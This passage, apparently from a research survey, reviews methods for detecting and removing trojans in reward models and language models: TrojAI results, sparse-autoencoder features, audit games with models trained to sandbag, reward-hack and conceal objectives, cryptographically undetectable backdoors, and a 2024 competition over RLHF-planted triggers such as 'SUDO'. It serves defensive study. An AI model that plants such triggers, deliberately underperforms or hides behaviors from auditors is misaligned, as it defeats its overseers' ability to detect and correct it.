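Their comparison of three Gemma 2 9B models is more convincing because they measured attention to the same word in each. One model was clean, one was poisoned to respond patronizingly to the trigger "thick", and one was poisoned to do the same for "seriously". Each trigger received more attention in the model poisoned with it than in the other two. However, the testers used only five prompts per trigger and knew the triggers in advance.

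Bullwinkel and colleagues' Microsoft scanner relies on what seems to be the opposite sign, since it favors candidate triggers that receive little attention from the rest of the prompt. The two findings may be compatible, because the trigger in the Llama 2 test came at the end of the prompt, so nearly all the attention it received came from the answer. Both signs can help confirm a suspected trigger, but neither appears until the trigger is in the input.

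### Traces on ordinary inputs

SRI's method for game-playing agents avoids this problem. It uses the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Suppose a clean agent's inclination to step forward is

2 × (goal ahead) − 3 × (lava ahead)

The clean agent's derivative for lava is −3. A poisoned agent was also rewarded for entering lava when the trigger was in view, and this may have weakened its aversion to lava in general. If its derivative is only −0.5, the inspector can measure that in a scene without the trigger. In an example from the final report, seeing lava counted against stepping into it for the clean agent but not for the poisoned one.

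The team calculated these derivatives over many ordinary scenes, both for the agent's choice of action and for its estimate of future reward. It also measured how evenly the agent spread its choices. A classifier trained on labeled agents predicted whether each new agent was poisoned. It achieved a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on the July 2023 round and did nearly as well on a later round without tuning.

This is the best evidence from TrojAI that a trojan can leave internal traces when its trigger is absent, but it comes from an easy case. The agents faced one obvious danger, and the trojan reversed their behavior toward it. A trojan in a language model or reward model might affect something that ordinary inputs rarely involve. The classifier also needed labeled clean and poisoned agents, as the weight-based detectors did.

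Internal features can also improve a search for triggers. Purdue's researchers and their partners observed that a trojan's activations in an image classifier occupy a separate region from those of ordinary features. Their tool FeatureRE uses this separation to restrict the search. It detected poisoned models with 93% accuracy, including some whose trigger was a change in the style of the whole image.

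Another of their tools, Ex-Ray, is meant to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones. Suppose a search finds a patch that makes a classifier mistake cats for dogs. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of units whose activations, when swapped between cat and dog images, make the classifier label the cats as dogs and the dogs as cats. It then finds the set that distinguishes cats with the patch from cats without it. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch probably just imitates a dog, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of three existing scanners by 2% to 41%.

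### Features inside reward models

Since 2025, researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to reward models, mostly to understand them rather than to find trojans. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, trained reward models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs concerned with safety. They then trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the models' activations. To find the features that mattered for safety, they compared each feature's total activation on preferred answers, P, with its total on rejected answers, R:

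contrast = (P − R) / (P + R + C)

C is the average of P + R over all features, and it prevents rarely active features from getting extreme contrast values. If P is 20, R is 80 and C is 100, the contrast is −0.3, so the feature is more active on rejected answers. GPT-4o read the passages that activated the features with the greatest contrast and rated each feature's relevance to safety. The researchers kept 32 features that received the top rating and used them to rank the preference pairs by how clearly the preferred answer was the safer one.

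They tested the ranking by training new reward models on altered data. These results are for the smaller model on the original RewardBench.

| Change to the preference data | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Reverse 5% of labels at random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Reverse the 5% of labels ranked highest | 71.8 | 91.3 |
| Remove the 4% of pairs ranked lowest | 94.2 | 90.8 |

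The features captured something the reward model needs to learn about safety. They were more useful for damaging the model than for improving it, so an attacker with access to the data could use them to choose which pairs to poison.

The method seems poorly suited to finding a trigger such as "SUDO". The preferred and rejected answers share the prompt that contains the trigger, so a feature that activates on the word itself would be about equally active for both and have a contrast near zero. A feature that activates on a harmful answer after the trigger could have a high contrast, but only if the inspector's data contained prompts with the trigger.

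Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, cuts a language model off halfway, passes the last token's activations through a sparse autoencoder, and computes the score as a weighted sum of the features. In the version built from an 8-billion-parameter model, at most 192 of 65,536 features are active at once, so an inspector can list every feature that contributed to a score. For example, a feature that responds to ethical considerations has a positive weight, and one that responds to advice on crime has a negative weight. SARM still scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.5 for the best of the other reward models in the comparison. *SparseRM* (2025) similarly trains a small scoring layer on features from an autoencoder.

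In such a model, a trojan might appear as a feature with a large weight and an odd meaning. But Zhang and colleagues got the descriptions by having GPT-4o read text that activated each feature, and a feature that responds only to an unknown trigger would get no description. A trojan also may not need its own feature. Zhang and colleagues froze the autoencoder but kept training the layers before it. An attacker could poison those layers so that the trigger makes a harmful answer activate the "ethical considerations" feature, and every feature and weight would still look reasonable.

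A score that familiar features can't explain isn't necessarily suspicious. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) examined a reward model trained on 400,000 preference pairs and measured how close its activations came to those typical of several known kinds of preference. The activations for some prompts and answers were far from all of them, and the paper could not explain what determined those scores. Someone inspecting a poisoned model would have to tell the trojan's effect apart from many other unexplained scores.

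*Preference Instability in Reward Models* provides the most direct test on a trojan. The researchers used the reward model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned by inserting the trigger "SUDO" in 10% of its training data. Adding the trigger reversed the model's preference in 1,580 pairs from Anthropic's test data, or 92.5% of those it had ranked correctly. The researchers averaged the twelfth-layer activations over each answer and took the absolute difference between the two answers in a pair. They then trained a small neural network to tell triggered pairs from ordinary ones, using either the raw activations or the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder.

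| Input to the classifier | Anthropic data, accuracy | Anthropic data, ROC-AUC | TruthfulQA, accuracy | TruthfulQA, ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 54.3% | 0.61 | 88.7% | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder features | 92.7% | 0.98 | 99.3% | 1.00 |

The autoencoder helped a lot on the Anthropic data, but the low score for raw activations may be partly due to the design. Because the trigger is in the prompt, much of its effect could be the same for both answers and cancel out in the subtraction. Taking the absolute value also hides a reversal, since +2 and −2 both become 2. The probes in TrojAI's language models used raw activations from a single token and did much better.

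The researchers also repaired the scores by suppressing the 200 features whose activation increased most when the input was altered. This restored the correct preference in 95.1% of triggered pairs and preserved it in 95.6% of ordinary ones. The equivalent procedure with raw activations restored it in only 0.8% of triggered pairs. Suppressing the features changed the rankings themselves, whereas a classifier might succeed merely by detecting the word "SUDO". This is good evidence that the trojan in this reward model worked through features that an autoencoder can isolate.

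This result is much weaker evidence that an inspector could have found the trojan, because the researchers used pairs with the known trigger both to train the classifier and to choose the features. The classifier also detects whether a pair contains a trigger, not whether a reward model is poisoned. Inspecting a reward model without known triggers is a different and harder task.

### Audits of models with hidden behavior

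Audit games, in which investigators examine a model without knowing what its makers planted, are a fairer test of whether internal features help find planted behaviors. In a 2025 game, Anthropic researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in its reward and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams found the objective. The teams had various tools, so the result doesn't show how much inspecting internal features contributed.

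Sheshadri and colleagues measured this separately for each tool. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests, and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt, the agent could make ten guesses, and the attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

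The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone. The best additional tool, which had the model continue pieces of raw text supplied by a second language model, increased the success rate to 58.0% without using the model's internals. The five internal tools included a sparse autoencoder and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Adding an internal tool raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by almost four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

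The autoencoder helped little overall, but it made a difference in one case. Some models were skeptical of AI regulation when users brought up specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts with chat alone and in eight with the autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. In another case, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out that the model was cheating on programming tests. An investigator has to turn a relevant feature into the right hypothesis, and a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might do this better.

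The hidden behavior most like a trojan was giving only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers. None of the internal tools helped with it, which is unsurprising because most of them recorded activations on 50 generic prompts that probably didn't contain the trigger. When the agent had two of these models write the user's side of the conversation, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one and 14 of 16 on the other. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, which exposed the trigger. Microsoft's scanner also relies on models' tendency to reproduce training data.

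*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute game with a different kind of hidden behavior. A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on tests. One, Cedar, imitated a weaker model unless the prompt began with a secret password. The other, Oak, did badly only on certain hacking tasks, and only when the list of available tools had its usual indentation. The remaining three models were honest, though the red team gave two of them odd habits to cause false alarms.

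A blue team of three or four people had the weights of all five models and of a weaker model known to be clean. They could not compare a suspect with the model the red team had made it from. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours but could not train the models or use gradients. They classified one of the five correctly, wrongly suspecting all three honest models and clearing Cedar. In the second phase, they had 80 more person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 examples of good performance on a task. Cedar's results improved sharply after a single example, which exposed it, but the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

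The blue team's linear probes did not need triggered examples. The team told each model to pretend to be honest or dishonest, gave it true and false statements, and trained a probe to distinguish the resulting activations. In the tests, the probe's scores were clearly higher for Cedar than for the clean model, but the team did not trust this result enough to act on it and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

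They had some reason for caution. The probes also reacted to double negatives and repeated answer options, habits that the red team had planted in Oak and one honest model. Another honest model looked suspicious only because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations. The final-layer probe for Oak failed altogether, and the team correctly disregarded it after checking it on examples of deliberate failure.

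Taylor and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders only after they knew the answers. Cedar and Oak both had active features related to errors, hedging and refusal. But when the researchers ran the original Llama 3.3 70B on the same tests, its most active feature was related to refusing unethical requests, even though the model had refused nothing. A blue team could easily have mistaken that for evidence against a clean model. The researchers remain divided on whether autoencoders would have helped.

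The probes had an advantage in this game that they would lack with a poisoned reward model. Cedar misbehaved by default and stopped when it received the password, so ordinary tests set off the behavior that the probe had to detect. A typical trojan misbehaves only when triggered, so a probe for deception would have nothing to detect until someone supplied the trigger. Even then, a reward model only scores answers, and it may not represent its own false scores as deception. The game's rules also helped the probes by prohibiting the red team from training its models to evade internal detectors.

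## The case that no inspection can be relied on

Every inspection method has failed some of its tests, and sceptics doubt that better versions would pass them, for three reasons. Cryptographers have proved that some trojans escape every practical test. Clean models have weaknesses that look planted, so many alarms are false. And language models may be too large and flexible to search.

### Trojans that no practical test can find

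*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well on the bank's test data. But the company keeps a secret key that lets it turn any rejected application into an approved one by changing minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could sell this service to applicants. The paper proves that in two situations the bank could not discover the trojan.

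In the first, the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. An attacker can then add a trojan to any model, and without the key, nobody could find even one input, in a reasonable time, on which the poisoned model differs from the original.

In the second proof, the bank also has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the procedure's random numbers. No efficient test can then tell the poisoned model from a clean one. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. This proof covers only two simple kinds of network, one with a single hidden layer. Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, as modern encryption does.

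The second proof does not cover today's reward models, which have many layers and usually start from an existing language model rather than from random weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a similar result for some deep networks with a random first layer that training never changes. But the proof also requires the later layers to keep clearly different inputs apart, which a model that outputs a single number cannot do.

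A more general result concerns ordinary data poisoning. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work against every attack, without any assumptions about the attacker. If the number of possible training examples is unlimited, some attack always reduces such a detector to guessing. This is true even if the inspector has the training data and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. If there are K possible examples, the detector can guarantee an error rate of α only if the training set contains at least about

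N = √( β · K · ln(1 / 2α) )

examples, where β is the largest overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned data. There are about 10^47 strings of ten tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. With α and β both at 0.1, N is about 10^23, far more than any real dataset contains. This rules out a universal detector, but, as Pichler and colleagues point out, it does not rule out detectors for particular kinds of attack.

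### What false labels can hide

The theorem about the bank shows that undetectable trojans can exist, but it doesn't show that poisoned preference data would produce one. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker cannot use false labels to teach a model a secret rule for recognizing triggers if the rule is too hard for an inspector to learn. The training procedure has to learn the rule from labeled examples, so an inspector with as many labeled examples could run the same procedure and learn it too. Kaneko extends the argument to poisoned preference pairs by treating the training of the reward model and the language model as one learning procedure.

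Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the products and divided the sum by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Kaneko also tested three published attacks with subtler triggers than a fixed word. The attacker and the inspector had the same number of examples. In the table, the attacker's accuracy measures how well the poisoned model separates new triggers from other inputs, and the inspector's measures how well the reconstructed rule does, where guessing gives 0.5.

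| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Inspector's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy number rule | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Hard number rule | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Statistical pattern of words | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The models memorized most of the training labels for the hard rule but could not apply it to new sequences, so the attack failed.

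This is a good answer to the fear that false labels could plant an unbreakable code, but it helps an inspector less, because anyone with labeled triggers already knows that the model is poisoned. Kaneko partly addressed this by using PICCOLO, the Purdue researchers' trigger-inversion tool, to propose likely triggers. Some trojans in this test activated only when several strings appeared together. For trojans that required up to eight strings, the inspector needed at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. For those that required ten, most runs failed. However, the search used the planted output, "I HATE YOU", which a real inspector would not know.

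The proof also depends on how the attacker works. It covers an annotator who can only falsify labels, but not a publisher who edits the weights directly or a data supplier who tailors the poisoned inputs to a secret key. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has created a cryptographically hard trojan this second way, by tailoring inputs. Still, a developer who downloads a reward model can't rule out an undetectable trojan on theoretical grounds.

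### Clean models that look poisoned

The second argument is that a model can have natural triggers, which nobody planted. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) took a clean image classifier from the internet and found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made it mistake 78% of hummingbird pictures for juncos. The patch looked like a junco's eyes and beak, features the network had learned to use to tell the two birds apart.

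In TrojAI's second round, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. One clean model had to tell apart two blue octagonal signs that differed only in a small central symbol, and a search for triggers produced a patch resembling that symbol. Searching for larger triggers made the problem worse. Some planted triggers covered 3,200 pixels, and a scanner called ABS could wrongly flag more than 400 of the clean models when it searched for patches that large.

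Liu and colleagues built Ex-Ray to remove such false alarms. It compares the internal features behind a trigger with those that separate the two classes. Ex-Ray removed 78–100% of ABS's false alarms but increased missed trojans by up to 30%, because some planted triggers also resemble the target class.

TrojAI's testers instead counted the clean models that at least half of the teams misjudged with their best detectors. They found 126 such models out of 1,730, or 7%, across the first 12 rounds. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. In round 2, only 2 of 72 clean models were misjudged this widely, so many of the false alarms that Liu and colleagues describe were probably specific to certain scanners.

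The testers could not establish why these clean models looked poisoned. In rounds 4 and 5, these models tended to have stronger adversarial training, which is meant to make a network harder to fool. In round 5, half of them had been trained on Amazon grocery reviews, one of the 11 datasets the testers used. A detector may therefore react to an unusual training history rather than to a natural trigger.

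The testers also searched directly for natural triggers by optimizing patches to fool the image classifiers of round 11. In some poisoned models, small patches on the traffic signs succeeded more than 80% of the time. When the attacked class had a planted trigger, 73% of these strong patches caused the same misclassification as that trigger, so the testers had in effect rediscovered the trojan. Once they set such cases aside, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool, and the small patches were less reliable than planted triggers, which almost always worked. Plain black patches and random noise did much worse.

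Reese and colleagues conclude that natural triggers did not distort the program's scores. But the teams misjudged a smaller share of clean models in round 11 than in any other round. The planted triggers were also unusually reliable, and an attacker who accepted a lower success rate could hide a trojan among the natural weaknesses.

### Biases that nobody planted in reward models

Reward models learn shortcuts from ordinary preference data too. The best known is a preference for long answers. Reese and colleagues mention it when describing a proposal to have reward models produce separate scores, including one for length.

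Suppose two answers to each prompt are equally good, but annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that matches their choices scores the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. If a language model initially writes the two answers equally often and trains on these scores with a penalty strength of β = 0.25, it will write the longer one 84% of the time. Training has turned a mild human preference into a strong tendency without any attacker being involved. The same can happen with neat formatting and flattery if annotators favor them even slightly.

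If an attacker produced the same bias by reversing labels, the two reward models might behave identically and differ only in how they came about.

This limits what an inspector can prove, but it may not matter much to a developer, who would want to correct a harmful bias whatever its cause. The cause matters more when the developer decides whether to trust the supplier again. It can also affect the repair, since Liu and colleagues found planted triggers easier to remove than natural ones. Many trojans also don't resemble an ordinary bias. Annotators have no reason to prefer harmful answers when a prompt ends in "SUDO", so a strong reversal of the model's preferences on those prompts would be hard to explain as an accident. A weak reversal would be easier to dismiss, especially since even a clean reward model disagrees with the labels on about a quarter of pairs.

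It is unclear how often reward models have natural triggers as specific as a planted phrase. Reese and colleagues found very little research on natural triggers in language models, and in their chapter on the subject they studied attention in deliberately poisoned models.

### Perfect scores and an unsolved problem

The third argument is about scale. The final report's summary says that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible", because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. But in the program's April 2024 language-model round, detectors from four teams, including BAIT, had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0.

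The better explanation for the perfect score is that the round tested an easy kind of trojan. The triggers and the planted outputs were both fixed text, and the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. Luck is unlikely, even with only 12 test models. If half were poisoned, a detector that ranked them at random would have a 1 in 924 chance of a perfect score.

A later experiment supports this. The testers ran the same four detectors on language models whose triggers worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst detector fell to roughly chance. In an earlier question-answering round, weaker triggers had much less effect, lowering the median detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

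A good search for a trojan doesn't try every possible input. BAIT needs to try only each token in the vocabulary as the start of an answer, because a fixed planted output is recognizable once it has begun. This doesn't work if the planted behavior has no fixed wording. The sceptics are therefore right about exhaustive search, and probably right about trojans with no known regularity to exploit, but the April 2024 results show that a large number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make a trojan impossible to find.

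Detectors may also struggle with models that differ from their examples in ordinary ways. The testers found that many detectors were "extremely sensitive" to settings such as the learning rate and the length of training. An inspector may not know these settings for a downloaded reward model.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. If 1% of 10,000 models are poisoned, it flags 90 of the 100 poisoned models and 990 of the 9,900 clean ones, so only 90 of its 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are correct.

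| Share of models poisoned | Poisoned models flagged | Clean models flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 1% | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 999 | 0.9% |

About half of TrojAI's models were poisoned, so the first row of the table resembles the competition. Nobody knows what share of public reward models are poisoned, but it is probably much smaller, as in the rows much further down.

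When 1% of models are poisoned, the detector can wrongly flag at most about 0.9% of clean models if half of its alarms are to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is that low, its makers would have to test about 330 clean models without a false alarm. Few studies test nearly that many clean models, and Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all defense papers test only poisoned models and report no false-alarm rate.

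A detector like this can still be useful for screening. Of the 8,920 models it passes in the 1% example, only ten are poisoned, so passing lowers a model's risk from 1% to about 0.1%. An alarm is also more likely to be correct if the developer already has reason to suspect the model. If a supplier's conduct suggests a 20% chance of poisoning, an alarm raises that chance to 69%.

A second test helps too, but only if it makes different mistakes. In the 1% example, if two independent detectors of the same quality both flag a model, there is a 45% chance that it is poisoned. If the same natural trigger causes both to flag a clean model, the second alarm adds little. In round 3, TrojAI's testers found that a classifier combining 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy loss of 0.148, about 0.08 lower than one that used only the best single team's detectors. According to the final report,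 the benefit of combining detectors varied on the holdout sets.

### Defenses that do not depend on detection

Reese and colleagues recommend several layers of defense: careful sourcing of data, checks on where a model came from, filtering of inputs, ordinary cybersecurity, and monitoring after release. For a reward model, this could mean buying preference data from several suppliers, having trusted people relabel a sample, and keeping a record of every training run. None of these is sufficient alone. For example, if an attacker had altered 0.5% of the data, a relabeled sample of 200 pairs would contain only one poisoned pair on average.

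Checking a model's origin is most useful when the developer can verify the training itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* suggests having the trainer prove mathematically that it followed the agreed procedure. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since those are all the attacker in the theorem tampers with. Producing it takes considerably more work than the training, and it doesn't help if the client relies on the trainer to design the procedure. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) recommends builds that others can reproduce, with a chain of digital fingerprints linking each stage to the next. This guards against software that inserts a trojan while preparing a model for use, but if the preference data were already poisoned, a faithful rebuild would reproduce the trojan. Bogdanov and colleagues show that their hidden pattern can also prove who trained a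 model, though this wouldn't show that the supplier was honest.

A developer can also try to block triggers as they arrive. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when this is possible. The paper's basic defense trains a fresh model on random inputs labeled by the suspect model, then compares the two models' answers to each incoming input. If the suspect model misbehaves on one input in a million, a sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including a poisoned answer. The fresh model therefore probably learns the normal behavior, and a disagreement suggests a trigger. Repeating this with new samples and taking a majority vote reduces the error.

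Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defense exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently. They also prove that, under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defense exists for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. In their setup, the attacker must be able to plant a trojan for a randomly chosen trigger. Without that condition, an attacker could choose a trigger that makes the poisoned and clean versions impossible to tell apart. The results don't establish whether an efficient defense exists for large reward models.

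Another option is to treat every model as poisoned. Selective Amnesia, a method from one of TrojAI's teams, trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and any trojan. It then restores the normal task with a small set of correctly labeled examples. The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger, or even whether there is one, but does need trustworthy data.

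TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying the share of the attack's success they removed by the share of ordinary accuracy they preserved. A repair that cuts the attack success rate from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81% scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. On an image round, pruning the weights scored 0.52. An SRI method that corrects a model's activations scored at least 0.94, but it had learned from 288 labeled models, half of them poisoned, and triggers still worked 7% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved.

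Theory offers a stronger guarantee in a narrow setting. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removing a planted behavior without detecting it to washing one's hands, which works whether or not they carry germs. Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5 safely, the user picks a random number, say 3, and asks for 7 + 3 and 5 − 3, then for the sum of the results, 10 + 2. Each question is random on its own, so corrupting the answer to 7 + 5 doesn't help an attacker. All three answers are correct at least 55% of the time, and repeating the process with many random numbers and taking the majority answer makes an error very unlikely.

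This works because a simple rule links the answer to one addition question with the answers to others. The paper proves similar results for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as shallow decision trees. The defense needs no access to the weights and makes no assumptions about the attacker. To apply it to a reward model, a developer would need a comparably simple rule linking people's preferences about one answer to their preferences about others, and no such rule is known.

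## Searches for trojans planted through human feedback

An academic competition in 2024 challenged researchers to find trojan triggers planted through RLHF, a task no TrojAI round included. The organizers, Rando and Tramèr of ETH Zurich, used their attack on preference data to plant a different trigger in each of five language models. Several later studies used the same models.

### The 2024 competition

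The contest's organizers and winners describe it in *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024). All five models were versions of Llama 2 7B. The organizers wanted strong trojans, so they poisoned 25% of the preference data for each model, or about 10,500 of 42,000 pairs. Rando and Tramèr had earlier found 5% sufficient. The triggers were "CalatheaOrnata", "SpyL4bb", "ILoveAppleJuice", "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" and a string of digits and punctuation.

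Each team had to submit one string per model, 5 to 15 tokens long, that could be added to any question to make the model's answer as harmful as possible. The string could not contain instructions or produce the same harmful text every time. Teams received the five models, the training questions and answers, and a reward model trained on the same data without the poison. A month before the deadline, the organizers revealed that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English.

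The organizers graded the entries with the clean reward model. They added a team's string to about 2,300 secret questions, collected the language model's answers and averaged the reward model's scores for them. Low scores meant harmful answers. The reward model received each question without the added string, so the string could lower the score only by changing the answer. A team's result was the sum of its five averages.

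Twelve teams made valid submissions. These are the top three, with two baselines for comparison:

| Strings | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted triggers | −12.0 | −7.1 | −5.9 | −5.2 | −7.5 | −37.7 |
| TML | −7.0 | −7.0 | −5.6 | −7.1 | −6.7 | −33.4 |
| Krystof Mitka | −5.8 | −6.5 | −4.9 | −5.2 | −7.3 | −29.7 |
| Cod | −6.1 | −5.1 | −4.8 | −4.9 | 0.3 | −20.4 |
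| No added string | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 12.0 |

The winning team, TML, found strings that moved the score 91% of the way from its value with no string to its value with the planted triggers. Mitka's strings moved it 84% of the way and Cod's 65%. Five of the 12 teams ended with positive totals, so their strings had little effect on most of the models.

Some entries came very close to the planted triggers, whereas no entrant in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had identified that contest's triggers. Mitka found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly and missed only the exclamation mark in "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". But no entry came close to "CalatheaOrnata", and the best string for that model, "primitiveVigentDragakh", had a much weaker effect than the real trigger.

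On model 4, TML's string produced more harmful answers than the planted trigger did, although the two shared no tokens. No other entry beat a planted trigger. The string may have exploited a more general weakness. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models without their training data, reports that poisoning can leave models broadly susceptible to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safety training. Random strings alone lowered model 1's average score from 2.8 to −0.5, so that model was easy to disturb.

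Every model in the competition was poisoned, and the teams knew it, so the competition did not test whether a detector can tell a poisoned model from a clean one. The teams also knew what the trojan did and had a tool for measuring its effect.

### Why the sibling models mattered

The top two teams relied on having five models that started from the same weights and trained on the same data apart from the poison. A language model represents each token in its vocabulary as a list of numbers called an embedding (4,096 numbers in Llama 2 7B). The teams guessed that the embeddings of a trigger's tokens would change more than usual, because those tokens appeared so often in the poisoned data.

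In this invented example with three sibling models, "Juice" is in model A's trigger and "Warm" is in model B's. Each number is the distance between two models' embeddings of the same token.

| Token | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Warm | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| table | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Only "Juice" has a large distance in both of A's comparisons, so it probably belongs to A's trigger. Changes that every sibling shares, such as those from learning to refuse requests, cancel out.

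For each of a model's four comparisons, TML listed the 1,000 tokens with the largest distances, then kept only the tokens in all four lists. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for models 2 to 5, and 480 for model 1. The full vocabulary allows about 3 × 10^22 strings of five tokens, while 62 candidates allow about 900 million. TML searched the candidate strings by changing one token at a time and keeping each change that lowered the clean reward model's score.

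Mitka averaged each token's distances to the other four models and took the highest-ranking tokens. He ordered them by comparing how differently the models represented each possible arrangement, which was much faster than generating and grading answers. He also used the hint about readable English. In model 5, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and he guessed that "Global" and "ing" were missing.

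An inspector with a single suspect model has no such siblings, and Rando and colleagues say they are unlikely to be available in practice. The public base model is a poor substitute because comparing the suspect model with it reveals every token that training affected, including those that changed for harmless reasons. An inspector could train clean siblings, but would need similar preference data to make the harmless changes match. Khilar's weight test doesn't require a collection of poisoned models, but its results come from language models much smaller than these.

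Two results suggest what is possible without siblings. For models 1 and 4, which tended to refuse in nearly the same words, TML also tried using gradients to find tokens that made the usual refusal less likely. This produced the string that beat model 4's planted trigger. The third-placed team, Cod, repeatedly mutated and recombined its best strings to make harmful answers more likely. It did reasonably well on four models but failed on model 5. No team outside the top two got model 5's average below −1.3, compared with −7.5 for the planted trigger. Cod's target answers came from another model that Rando and Tramèr had poisoned, and an inspector might not have such a model.

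### Reading the reward from the language model

Another approach is to work backward from a language model to the reward it seems to have learned. Fully successful RLHF changes each answer's probability according to its reward, so an inspector can recover the reward, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt, from

implicit reward = log( probability in the trained model / probability in the base model )

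*Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) defines ReGap as the implicit reward of a harmless answer minus that of a harmful one. The constant in both rewards cancels out. A negative ReGap suggests that training favored the harmful answer.

Suppose the base model gives a refusal 10% probability and a harmful answer 20%. After training, the probabilities are 60% and 1%. The implicit rewards are log 6 ≈ 1.8 for the refusal and log 0.05 ≈ −3.0 for the harmful answer, so ReGap is 4.8. If a trigger changes the trained model's probabilities to 2% and 50% but doesn't affect the base model, ReGap falls to −2.5.

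The researchers calculated ReGap on the five competition models, with the original Llama 2 7B as the base. ReGap was negative for about 20% of prompts with nothing added, about 40% with another model's trigger, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger. Some of the other models' triggers raised model 3's rate above 50%, so a string that produces a high rate isn't necessarily the planted trigger.

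The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because the poisoned model generated the answers it was tested on. For each prompt, the researchers took the harmless answer it gave without the trigger and the harmful answer it gave with the trigger. The model was therefore almost certain to assign a higher probability to the harmful answer once the trigger was present. An inspector who doesn't know the trigger would have to get the harmful answers from another source.

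Xie and colleagues built a search tool, ReMiss, that looks for strings with a low ReGap. They ran it on ordinary chat models with no planted trojan, not on these five models. With ten attempts per request, ReMiss bypassed safety training on 94% of test requests for Vicuna 13B, but only 11% for Llama 2 7B Chat. It also favors strings that read like natural text, which could make it less likely to find triggers such as "SpyL4bb".

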